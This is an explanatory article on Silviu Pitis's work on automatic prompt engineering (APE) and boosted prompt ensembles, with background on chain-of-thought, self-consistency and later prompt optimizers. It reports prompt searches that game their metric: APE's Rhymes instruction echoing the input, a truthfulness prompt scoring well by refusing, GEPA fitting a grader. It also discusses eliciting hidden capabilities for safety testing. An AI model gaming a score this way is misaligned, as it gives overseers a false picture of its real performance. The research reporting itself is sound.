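# Silviu Pitis's work on automatic prompt engineering and boosted prompt ensembles

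## What problem did the two papers address, and what was Pitis's part in them?

Automatic prompt engineering methods use software, rather than a person, to search for the prompt that makes a language model perform best. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, called a prompt, and generates a likely continuation piece by piece. Silviu Pitis, a machine learning researcher who works mainly on how to specify goals and rewards for AI agents, co-authored two papers on such methods as a doctoral student at the University of Toronto. *Large Language Models are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) presented Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), in which a language model proposes instructions and the highest-scoring one is selected. *Boosted Prompt Ensembles for Large Language Models* (Pitis, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented a method that builds several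 prompts from problems on which the model's own answers disagreed, then takes a vote among the answers those prompts produce.

Users of language models in 2022 knew that the same model could fail a task under one wording and succeed under another, but nobody could reliably tell in advance which wording would work. Both papers started from this problem. Zhou and colleagues compare a language model to a computer that runs programs written in ordinary English. It can run many such programs, but how it processes them may not be intuitive to a person, and the only way to measure an instruction's quality is to run it. So people tried one phrasing after another. This practice became known as prompt engineering, which the APE paper defines as optimizing the language of a prompt to elicit the best possible performance.

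### Prompts with and without examples

The standard terms for prompting come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets an instruction but no worked examples. In few-shot prompting, the prompt also includes examples of the task with their answers, typically 10 to 100 in that paper, though later work often uses only eight. Neither method involves training, so the model's parameters don't change.

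Examples in a prompt usually help, but accuracy can be sensitive to details such as their order. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier measurement in which reordering the examples raised GPT-3's accuracy on a sentiment test from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best result then known.

An ordinary few-shot example gives a question and its answer: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so the answer is 11. Wei and colleagues' contribution was to include the working as well: 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. These written steps are called a chain of thought, and a model that sees a few of them tends to write its own. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after ordinary examples, but after examples with working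 it wrote that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models (PaLM was Google's model at the time) on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Two control experiments help explain the gain. In one, the prompt led the model to output a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. In the other, the reasoning came after the answer. Both did about as well as ordinary prompting. So the model had to write meaningful steps before answering, and neither extra length nor the presence of reasoning in the examples was enough by itself. Models well below about 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and gained nothing.

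### Self-consistency

Wei and colleagues had the model take the likeliest next word at every step (greedy decoding), which yields one chain and one answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled instead. They let some randomness into the choice of words, drew many chains from the same prompt, threw away the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. If $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the final answers of $m$ chains, the method returns

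$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 if chain $i$ ended in answer $a$ and 0 if it did not. The sum counts votes and the arg max picks the winner.

Suppose a model answers the cafeteria question five times and gets 9, 3, 9, 29 and 9. The 3 comes from a chain that left out the new apples, and the 29 from one that left out the apples used for lunch. Self-consistency returns 9 because it is the most common answer. The agreement for 9 is the share of sampled answers that match it, which here is 3/5, or 0.6. Pitis and colleagues use agreement to find problems on which a model's answers are uncertain.

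Voting should help if correct lines of reasoning, however different, reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and their results fit it. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on GSM8K rose from 60.1% to 78.0%, and PaLM's from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2, a much weaker model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. That small gain is about what one would expect, since a vote needs the right answer to turn up reasonably often. Voting also fails when the same wrong answer comes up most often. If three of the five chains had forgotten lunch, the method would have returned 29.

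Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that chain. On GSM8K with PaLM, the best weighted version scored 74.1%, against 74.4% for an unweighted count. The model assigned nearly the same probabilities to good and bad chains, so these were little help in telling them apart. Agreement between samples did help, but it required generating 40 answers instead of one. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

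### One sentence, 61 points

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known demonstration of how much wording could matter, using a method that needed no examples. They put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer and let it continue, then fed the question and the resulting reasoning back to the model with a cue for the final answer. With text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a test of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

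The same model scored 33.8% on MultiArith with eight ordinary examples and 93.0% with eight that included chains of thought. Careful hand-written examples still worked better than a single general-purpose sentence, but the sentence had produced most of the improvement.

Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen openings on MultiArith. Some of them:

| Text at the start of the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
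| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| (nothing added) | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

As one would expect, openings that invite reasoning help and irrelevant ones do not, but the sizes of the effects are much harder to guess. Few people would have predicted that the single word "First," would score within two points of the best opening, or that dropping "step by step" would lower the score by 21 points.

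The baseline score also depends on wording. The 17.7% baseline used an answer cue that asked for a numeral. With a plain "The answer is", the baseline was 22.7% and the step-by-step version scored 79.3%, so the gain was still large. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same change raised the baseline from 12.7% to 54.3%, slightly above the step-by-step version's 52.3%. Since guessing would get about half of these questions right, the 12.7% probably reflects answers in an unusable form more than bad reasoning. Large gains from a prompt are worth checking against a baseline that has also been carefully worded.

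### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, without further training. The MultiArith result is a clear example. "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic or information about the problems, and the model's parameters did not change, so the ability to solve the extra problems must already have been in the model. However, the phrase revealed an ability to solve them by writing out the working, and the same model still mostly failed when it had to answer at once.

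Safety researchers later took up the term because someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities with a poor prompt may wrongly conclude that it lacks them. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques, including prompts that encourage breaking a task into parts, giving the model tools, and choosing among several candidate answers. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a broader definition that also includes finetuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. The goal there is to find the score a model could reach with as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make, though the paper says there is no clear point at which to stop trying because some further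 improvement is always possible.

A successful prompt shows that a model has an ability, but a failed one shows very little because a different prompt might have worked. Nordby (2025) makes this point in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* and concludes that strengthening and automating the search should make evaluators less likely to miss an ability. This is a fair explanation of why methods like APE interest people who have no particular need for better arithmetic scores.

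The 61-point jump dates from 2022. Developers have since trained models on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning, and many models now write it out without being prompted. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, repeated the comparison on GSM8K with three small models from 2024. The famous sentence raised Mathstral-7B from 83.8% to 86.1% and Qwen2.5-7B from 88.6% to 90.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, which has no special training for reasoning, gained more, from 67.3% to 81.4%. On a sample problem that the researchers chose to highlight the difference, Llama first gave a wrong answer, reached the right one in its explanation, and then returned to the wrong one.

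Human-written examples had begun to lower some models' scores. Mathstral scored at most 74.2% with them, almost ten points less than with the question alone. Pushkin and colleagues attribute this to distraction, because the model has to imitate someone else's style and format while solving the problem. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Meincke and colleagues that explicitly asking for a chain of thought brings minimal benefit in models that reason internally before they reply.

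### What remained to automate

Kojima and colleagues had found their sentence by hand and left open how to create better ones automatically. The APE paper took up a similar question for instructions in general. Automatic methods already existed, but many treated a prompt as a string of numbers and adjusted it using gradients (calculations of how each small change would affect the result). This requires access to the inside of the model. By 2022 many of the strongest models were available only through commercial interfaces that might not provide that access, and the calculations required more computing as models grew. Zhou and colleagues therefore searched among instructions in plain language, which anyone who can send text to a model can test.

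A few-shot prompt needs examples as well as instructions, and somebody has to choose them. Pitis and colleagues point out that this can take substantial manual work for each new task, and that the available advice was contradictory. One recent paper recommended the longest questions with the most complex reasoning, while another recommended shorter questions with shorter explanations. Their method chooses examples automatically, based on where the model's answers disagree. It builds directly on self-consistency, which is also the main method they compare it with.

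### Pitis's career and share of the work

Pitis came to the field from law. According to the University of Toronto's *What do we want AI to optimize for?*, he had just graduated from Harvard Law School in the summer of 2015 and was working at a New York firm when he took a course on neural networks to see whether he could automate some of his repetitive administrative work. He then did a master's degree at Georgia Tech and a doctorate at Toronto under Jimmy Ba. In the last year of his doctorate, he won a US$150,000 grant from OpenAI's Superalignment programme for research on aligning AI systems with human values, which is much closer to his main interest than prompting is.

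The Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, lists Pitis as a CIFAR AI Safety Postdoctoral Fellow working with Sheila McIlraith. The University of Michigan announced in *CSE welcomes six new faculty* that he would join its computer science division as an assistant professor in fall 2026.

Pitis's role differed greatly between the two papers. The APE paper has seven authors and marks the first three, Yongchao Zhou, Andrei Ioan Muresanu and Ziwen Han, as equal contributors. Pitis is fifth, between Keiran Paster and Harris Chan, and Ba is last. Machine learning papers usually list the people who did most of the work first and the supervisor last, which suggests that APE is chiefly the work of the first three, with Pitis as a collaborator. On the boosting paper, Pitis is first author and the contact for correspondence, followed by Michael R. Zhang, Andrew Wang and Ba, who is again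 last. Its acknowledgements thank Chan, Paster and Zhou from the APE team for comments and discussions.

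## How does APE find an instruction, and how good are the ones it finds?

APE takes a few examples of a task, each an input paired with the output someone wants, and returns one instruction in plain English. For a task such as forming plurals, one pair would be "cat" and "cats". A good instruction leads the model to the right output on inputs that played no part in the search. With $Q$ for an input, $A$ for the wanted output and $\rho$ for an instruction, Zhou and colleagues define the best instruction as

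$$\rho^{\star} = \arg\max_{\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(Q,A)}\left[ f(\rho, Q, A) \right]$$

Here $f$ scores the model on one pair when the model follows the instruction $\rho$, the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that score over the pairs the task could produce, and the arg max picks the instruction with the highest average. Nobody can try every possible instruction, so APE searches only among the ones a language model proposes.

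### The search, step by step

APE starts by having a language model guess the instruction from examples. The prompt says that someone gave a friend an instruction and five inputs, and that the friend wrote an output for each. It then lists the input-output pairs and ends with "The instruction was", which the model completes with a guess. APE samples many completions to get many candidate instructions. Zhou and colleagues call this forward generation, because the model writes from left to right and the instruction has to come last. Reverse generation uses a model that can fill a gap in the middle of a text, so the template can open with "I instructed my friend to", leave a blank for the instruction, and put the pairs after it.

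Next, APE runs each candidate on training examples and scores it. The default score is execution accuracy, the share of examples the model answers correctly when it follows the instruction. The alternative is the log probability of the right answer, $\log P(A \mid [\rho; Q])$, where $[\rho; Q]$ is the instruction followed by the input. Log probability can distinguish an instruction that nearly works from one that is far off, even when both have zero execution accuracy. Execution accuracy tracked test performance better across Zhou and colleagues' 24 tasks, though they had thought the finer signal might help.

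To avoid wasting compute on bad instructions, APE first scores all the candidates on a small subset of the training examples and drops the low scorers. It scores the remaining candidates on a new subset, updates their running averages, and repeats the process until only a few are left. It then scores those few on the whole training set and selects the one with the highest score.

APE can also include an optional step called resampling, in which the model writes variations on the best candidates and APE scores those too. Resampling raised the overall quality of the pool for about three rounds, but the best instruction tended to stay the same, and APE uses only the best one. In a comparison on six tasks, resampling helped slightly where APE trailed the human instructions and made little difference elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues therefore left it out by default, so APE samples about 50 instructions,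 tests them, and keeps the best one.

The number of samples matters more. When Zhou and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 4 to 128, the selected instruction's test accuracy kept rising, with diminishing returns, and matched that of human-written instructions at 64. Selection also makes up for poor proposals. Half of the strongest model's instructions were off topic when the task was to pick out words starting with a given letter. Smaller models wrote fewer good instructions but usually produced some. They weren't cheaper to use, though, because their instructions were longer and most of the cost came from running those instructions on the larger model.

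### Results on text-davinci-002

The main test used 24 small language tasks assembled by Or Honovich and colleagues, such as finding antonyms, adding two numbers and translating single words. On text-davinci-002, APE's instructions had an interquartile mean accuracy of 0.810, against 0.749 for human-written ones. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, which limits the effect of extreme results. APE also beat an earlier method on every task. The earlier method used the model's instruction without testing alternatives, so the comparison is good evidence that selection improves the instructions.

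Zhou and colleagues reported human-level results on 19 of the 24 tasks in the abstract of the paper's first version, and on all 24 in the revised abstract. Between the two versions, they found better search settings and re-ran the five tasks that had fallen short. Accuracy rose from 0.622 to 1.00 at rewriting sentences in the passive, and from 0.126 to 0.612 at picking the animals out of a list. Three of the five new averages are still below the human ones, by at most 0.01. The count of 24 is also slightly generous because re-running only the failed tasks could not lower it.

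On 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, the paper reports that APE matched or beat the default human prompt on 17, with 13 wins and 4 ties. The largest gain was in counting objects, from 2 to 44 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is expert human performance. The largest loss was in choosing humorous misspellings of film and band names, from 1.3 to -14.7. With APE's prompts, the model scored 18 or lower on 13 of the 21 tasks. "Human-level" in the paper's title therefore describes how well APE writes prompts, and a model using those prompts can still do little better than random guessing on the task itself.

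Zhou and colleagues also used APE to look for a better version of "Let's think step by step". They collected reasoning chains that the original phrase had produced, discarded those that ended in wrong answers, and searched for a phrase beginning with "Let's" that made the remaining chains most likely. The best phrase they found began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and added that the purpose was to be certain of the answer. It scored 82.0% on MultiArith, against 78.7% for the original phrase, and 43.0% on GSM8K, against 40.7%. The GSM8K gain amounts to about 30 more correct answers out of 1,319. The new phrase improved results on 6 of the 12 tasks they tried. Most of the improvement over using no such phrase had already come from the original, which Kojima and colleagues found by hand.

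### High scores for the wrong behavior

In Rhymes, one of the 24 tasks, the model must produce another word that rhymes with the input. APE's winning instruction was to write a function that outputs the input with its first letter capitalized, which turns "sing" into "Sing". Every word rhymes with itself, so this scored a perfect 1.00. Four of the five instructions left after filtering relied on the same loophole. The fifth was an instruction to produce a rhyme, and it scored 0.55.

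Zhou and colleagues then followed the winning instruction with worked examples of real rhymes, such as "sing" and "ring", which contradicted it. Its accuracy fell to 0.03, while the honest instruction's rose to 0.61. Choosing instructions by their accuracy with examples in place reduced the problem, but Rhymes still counts among the 24 successes. The ordinary test set could expose an instruction that fit only the training pairs, but it could not have caught this problem, which came from the scoring rule used on both sets.

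APE failed in a different way on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. Zhou and colleagues searched for instructions using 100 of the questions and tested them on the other 717. Automated judges rated whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. One of the instructions selected for truthfulness told the model to answer reporters truthfully but refuse any question that seemed irrelevant. Because a refusal avoids saying anything false, 95% of the answers were rated true, but only 22% were informative and 17% were both.

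The problem here was the choice of target, which a second measure could reveal. Instructions selected for producing answers that were both true and informative did so 37% to 44% of the time, compared with about 30% for a human-written prompt. Most answers therefore still failed on at least one count. Zhou and colleagues don't emphasize the improvement over the human prompt because nobody had chosen that prompt carefully.

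### Instructions that suit only one model

An instruction that APE selected for one model often worked badly on another. Zhou and colleagues swapped instructions between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 (which they call InstructGPT) on six tasks, and accuracy dropped significantly in both directions. GPT-3 did much better with the instructions it had generated than with human ones, although some read like nonsense. Its prompt for the passive task, which scored 1.00, was mostly a string of example sentences. Several others also included examples, so they probably worked partly as few-shot prompts.

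The chain-of-thought phrase had mixed results elsewhere too. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), which introduced a later method called OPRO, reports its GSM8K scores on two Google models. On PaLM 2-L, the phrase scored 58.8%, well below the 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and slightly below the 60.8% for "Let's solve the problem." On text-bison, it scored 65.6%, compared with 64.4% for the step-by-step phrase. A phrase that scores two or three points higher on one model may just suit that model.

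### Later prompt optimizers

By default, APE makes no use of failed candidates, but later methods try to. OPRO's prompt includes up to 20 of the best instructions so far with their scores, and the model writes eight new ones at each step. With PaLM 2-L, this produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on GSM8K. That figure is somewhat flattering because the comparison lists the instruction that did best on the test set. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) found that the method's performance depended on the model. OPRO's phrase scored 76.9% on Gemini-Pro, compared with 71.3% for "Let's think step by step", but only 28.0% on Llama-2-70b, compared with 39.4%.

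Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, introduced MIPRO, which searches for instructions and worked examples at the same time for software that chains several model calls. It uses a statistical model of past results to choose which combinations to try. MIPRO beat the methods they compared it with on five of seven programs, by up to 13% in accuracy.

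GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest use of failures. It runs a prompt on a few examples and passes the whole transcript, with any error messages or comments from the grader, to a language model that works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. GEPA also keeps any prompt that does best on at least one example, even if its average is lower, because always revising the prompt with the best average tended to get stuck. Across six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA gained 12.19 points on average, against 5.64 for MIPROv2, an updated version of MIPRO. Prompts tuned on the smaller Qwen3 8B still gained 9.00 points on GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA's prompts contain detailed guidance about the task, which may be why they transferred better than APE's short instructions.

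Agrawal and colleagues did not test APE, but Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-MII*, compared it with GEPA on 90 text classification datasets. They measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every label equal weight. Their own method, Prompt-MII, trains a model on thousands of other datasets to write a good instruction in one attempt. These are the results with 100 training examples per dataset:

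| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.253 | 0.303 |
| APE | 0.288 | 0.356 |
| GEPA | 0.299 | 0.347 |
| Prompt-MII | 0.405 | 0.424 |
| All the examples in the prompt | 0.430 | 0.482 |

APE and GEPA performed about equally well, although APE used around 2,000 model calls per dataset and GEPA 150. Both did far worse than putting the examples in the prompt, though that makes the prompt much longer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that such small models may be poor at diagnosing their own mistakes, which would hurt GEPA in particular.

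GEPA also loses its advantage when the only feedback is a single overall score. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with a simplified version of APE, a budget of 30 prompts and ten tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. On average, APE matched or beat a rival method in 56% of comparisons. The figure was 58% for OPRO, and 49% and 40% for two more elaborate methods, TextGrad and PromptBreeder. Only Lin and colleagues' own method was clearly ahead, at 81%. APE can also supply the starting prompts for another method. In *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (2025), OPRO performed similarly whether it started from APE's prompts or from scratch, but starting from scratch cost 18% more on average.

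### Does prompt search still help recent models?

Prompt optimization helps some models. *APEX* (2026) reports that a new optimizer raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average on three benchmarks by 11.2 points, to 60.5%, while GEPA, another optimizer, reached 54.5%. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), optimized prompts beat handwritten ones that followed current best practice, though the experiments covered only two benchmarks and four models.

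*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test of six optimizers, including GEPA and MIPROv2 but not APE, on eight cheaper models. Four models became significantly better at solving chess puzzles, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, from 26.3% to 33.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna did not improve with any optimizer, and a method that only adds worked examples cut its score from 31.7% to 23.2%. Every search started from a one-sentence instruction, so a careful person might have achieved some of the same gains by rewriting it themselves. The gains on puzzles did not significantly improve play against a chess engine.

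Prompts again transferred unpredictably between models. Lesort and colleagues tried prompts from one model on another in 49 pairings, and scores rose in 31 and fell in 16. The prompt that had helped Flash Lite most lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes a similar problem between tasks, where edits that help on one benchmark frequently fail on another.

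The most negative results come from *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026), which tested four kinds of optimizer, mostly on qwen3.8-flash, and found no significant gain over the starting prompt. Yang and Li's explanation is that a better prompt can fix misunderstandings about the task or the answer format, but can't supply knowledge the model lacks or extend a response that hits a length limit. This seems right, and it helps explain why gains vary so much. But many of the experiments used only 20 test examples, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

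Yang and Li did find one large gain, on a financial analysis task where GEPA raised GPT-6's score from about 0.70 to 0.84. The new prompt included rules that GEPA had reconstructed from the grader's feedback, and removing them lowered the score by 0.035. About a quarter of the gain therefore came from fitting the grader, a milder form of what happened on Rhymes. The rest appears to come from clearer instructions.

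A prompt's wording can still greatly reduce a recent model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics competition without contradicting the task. The prompt they found added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer, so the model may well have kept its mathematical ability.

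APE searches only over the wording of an instruction, so it leaves the rest of a model's setup unchanged. That includes the software around the model, which controls what information the model receives and what it can keep from one step to the next. The setup can affect results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup and 62.7% with the standard one from ARC Prize, the organization behind the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep.

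## How does boosted prompting choose its examples, and what does it gain?

Boosting combines several weak predictors into one accurate predictor. It trains them in sequence, each time emphasizing the examples that earlier predictors got wrong, and then takes a vote among them, usually giving more weight to the more accurate ones. Pitis and colleagues apply this idea to few-shot prompts, building an ensemble in which each new prompt takes its worked examples from problems that the model answers inconsistently.

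Pitis and his coauthors compare boosted prompting with self-consistency and with bagging. Bagging also takes a vote among several few-shot prompts but picks their examples at random, so any advantage over it should come from the choice of examples.

### How the algorithm builds its prompts

The train-time version needs one starting prompt and a small set of problems with known final answers, such as 200 from GSM8K. Nobody has to write out solutions because the model supplies its own chains of thought. Each round works as follows:

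1. The model answers every training problem ten times using the newest prompt, and the algorithm adds these answers to those from earlier rounds.
2. The algorithm drops any problem that the model has never answered correctly.
3. It ranks the remaining problems by agreement with the correct answer, takes the 24 with the lowest agreement, and draws 8 of them at random.
4. For each of the 8, it finds the five correct chains of thought with the most steps (judged by counting full stops and line breaks) and picks one of the five at random.
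5. It joins the eight problems and their chains into a new prompt.

The rounds continue until there are ten prompts. To answer a new question, the model generates ten answers from each prompt, and the most common of the 100 becomes the final answer.

The algorithm measures agreement across all the answers collected so far, from every prompt. If every sample is correct, the model can already solve the problem, and using it as an example probably helps little. If none is correct, there is no correct chain of reasoning to put in the prompt. The algorithm therefore looks for problems that the model can solve but usually doesn't. Pitis and colleagues suspect that the random draws help by preventing duplicate prompts, but they did not test values other than 24 and five.

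The test-time version builds its prompts from the test questions themselves. It has no known answers, so it treats the majority answer as correct if agreement is high enough. The threshold is 0.7 for open-ended questions and 0.8 for multiple choice, where fewer answers are possible. Among the questions that pass, the algorithm again gives priority to those with the lowest agreement when choosing examples. It also treats the answer to every passing question as final and stops sampling that question, which saves a lot of computation. This version needs all the questions at the start, though Pitis and colleagues also describe an online variant that adds prompts as questions arrive.

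Suppose the model has answered four problems ten times each:

| Correct answers | Train-time version | Test-time version, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Third choice | Second choice |
| 7 | Second choice | First choice |
| 3 | First choice | Normally ruled out |
| 0 | Ruled out | Normally ruled out |

The train-time version gives priority to the problem with three correct answers, which the threshold normally excludes. The test-time version uses low agreement as a sign that a problem is hard and high agreement as a sign that its answer is right, so it must use easier examples. Worse, if the seven wrong answers to the third problem were all the same, that answer would have an agreement of 0.7 and would enter the next prompt as if it were correct.

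### Results on Codex

The main experiments used code-davinci-002, also known as Codex, with 100 samples per question for every method. AQUA consists of multiple-choice algebra problems. MMLU570 has ten questions from each of 57 academic subjects, and CMATH420 has 420 competition mathematics problems. These are average accuracies over three runs, in percent:

| Method | AQUA | GSM8K | MMLU570 | CMATH420 |
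|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, few-shot prompt | 57.0 | 81.0 | 70.2 | 36.8 |
| Test-time boosting, same starting prompt | 61.7 | 83.3 | 68.1 | 39.0 |
| Bagging, small training set | 61.3 | 83.2 | 70.4 | 36.5 |
| Train-time boosting, small training set | 63.4 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 38.7 |
| Standard error of each average | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Train-time boosting beat both alternatives on all four datasets. Its lead over bagging is clear on GSM8K and CMATH420, fairly clear on AQUA, and small enough on MMLU570 to be chance. However, the standard errors cover only the randomness between runs. AQUA has 254 test questions, so the 2.1-point lead there is about five questions and could change with a different set of questions.

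Bagging accounts for much of boosted prompting's improvement over self-consistency. It gained 4.3 of the 6.4 points on AQUA and 2.2 of the 4.2 on GSM8K. Choosing hard problems added about two more points on each dataset. The bagged prompts also used long chains of thought, so the length of the reasoning doesn't explain those two points.

A good single prompt could do nearly as well. Pitis and colleagues also tested self-consistency with "complexity" prompts, which use examples with many reasoning steps. They class these prompts as requiring a larger dataset or targeted manual work. This approach scored 85.1% on GSM8K, about the same as train-time boosting, and 40.4% on CMATH420, where train-time boosting scored 38.7%. Boosting was ahead on AQUA, by 63.4% to 60.7%. Its main benefit may therefore be to save people the work of finding a good prompt.

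Pitis and colleagues report that boosting improves on self-consistency at every level of annotation, meaning the amount of human-labelled material available. Boosting won 15 of the 19 direct comparisons in their table that started from the same kind of prompt. With complexity prompts, it lost on MMLU570 (70.6% to 70.1%) and CMATH420 (40.4% to 40.0%). With examples the model wrote itself, it lost on CMATH420 (30.2% to 29.8%). These three differences are small enough to be noise.

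The fourth loss is harder to dismiss because it is almost four times the standard error of the difference. With the ordinary few-shot prompt, boosting lowered accuracy on MMLU570 from 70.2% to 68.1%. The summary holds for averages across datasets, but with complexity prompts the average gain is less than 0.1 points. Pitis and colleagues don't explain the MMLU570 result. Since the train-time version raised accuracy on the same dataset, wrong answers in the test-time prompts are a plausible cause.

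On CMATH420, test-time boosting scored 0.3 points higher than train-time boosting. The 71 training problems were all at the easiest level, while the test covered every level, so prompts built from the test questions may have suited the task better. Pitis and colleagues take this as some support for the idea that test-time boosting can adapt to new kinds of problem, but the difference is too small to show much.

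### Bad starting prompts and weak models

To test how much boosting depends on its starting prompt, Pitis and colleagues began with two nonsense examples, a question about the capital of Flibbertigibbet and another about the number of lollipops in a pile of fluffernutter. Self-consistency with this prompt scored 70.3% on GSM8K, and test-time boosting raised that to 79.7%. On AQUA, accuracy rose from 48% to 54.7%. The gains are large, though these are single runs.

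The nonsense prompt contained no mathematics and the method had no correct answers to learn from, so the improvement came from the model's own solutions to other questions. This makes it the paper's clearest example of elicitation. On GSM8K, starting from the nonsense prompt scored 10.7 points lower than starting from the ordinary few-shot prompt, and boosting narrowed the gap to 3.6 points. A gap remains partly because the nonsense prompt is still one of the ten whose answers are counted in the vote.

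Boosted prompting needs a model that can already solve some problems. On text-curie-001, a much weaker model, test-time boosting lowered accuracy on AQUA from 18.1% to 13.0% and on GSM8K from 3.9% to 3.1%. Random guessing among AQUA's five options would get about 20%. A model this weak produces very few sound chains of thought to use in the next prompt.

Gains were also small on gpt-3.5-turbo, the strongest model tested. Train-time boosting scored 76.4% on AQUA and 88.2% on GSM8K, compared with 75.2% and 87.7% for bagging. The test-time version beat self-consistency by 0.8 and 0.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run with 40 samples per question, so differences this small could easily be chance. The gains on text-davinci-003 were more convincing, at about two points.

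Other changes to the method made little difference. Giving more accurate prompts more weight, as classical boosting does with its members, changed accuracy by at most 0.5 points, up on two datasets and down on two. Splitting the 100 samples among 20, 33 or 50 prompts gave between 62.6% and 63.0% on AQUA, compared with 63.4% for ten prompts. Choosing chains of thought at random, without regard to length, lowered the train-time score on AQUA to 62.2% and the test-time score from 61.7% to 60.2%.

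### When the majority is wrong

Agreement was a good guide to correctness on GSM8K. In one run of test-time boosting, 1,039 of the 1,319 questions had passed the 0.7 threshold by the tenth round, and 92% of their answers were right, compared with 46% for the other 280. But the algorithm still treated about 80 wrong answers as correct.

These mistakes can end up in the prompt as worked examples. Pitis and colleagues print one prompt from a GSM8K run in which two of the eight examples are wrong. In one, Elijah has two dogs that weigh 15 and 30 pounds, and Kory's dog weighs 60. The task is to find the total weight of all three, but the model's solution leaves out Kory's dog and gives 45. In the other, Sara is saving for clothes by babysitting and mowing lawns. The solution leaves out the babysitting money, so it has Sara mowing the lawn 15 times when 10 would be enough.

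An error rate of one in four is much higher than the 8% among all the questions that passed. This is only one prompt, but a higher rate is expected when a method picks the least certain of its accepted answers. Lowering the threshold lets in harder problems but also more errors. When Pitis and colleagues varied the threshold on AQUA, final accuracy changed almost one for one with the accuracy of the examples in the prompts.

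Low agreement can be misleading too. One of the five AQUA questions with the lowest agreement was a list of seven numbers with no question. Another was so badly misspelled that it was hard to read. Low agreement was appropriate for these, but they would make poor examples.

Pitis and colleagues therefore suggest checking answers another way, such as with a verifier (a separate model that judges whether a solution is correct) or a debate in which two models argue for different answers before a judge. With a reliable check, the test-time version could accept a correct answer that only three samples in ten had reached, and so use hard problems that only the train-time version can use now. The paper doesn't test either idea.

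### Criticism and alternatives

Boosted prompting needs only one prompt at the start and builds each later prompt in response to the answers so far. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PREFER*, cite it and object that existing prompt ensembles need a fixed set of prompts prepared in advance. The objection fairly describes some earlier methods but mostly doesn't apply to boosted prompting. It does apply in one respect, because the algorithm never revises a prompt after adding it, so a wrong example stays in use.

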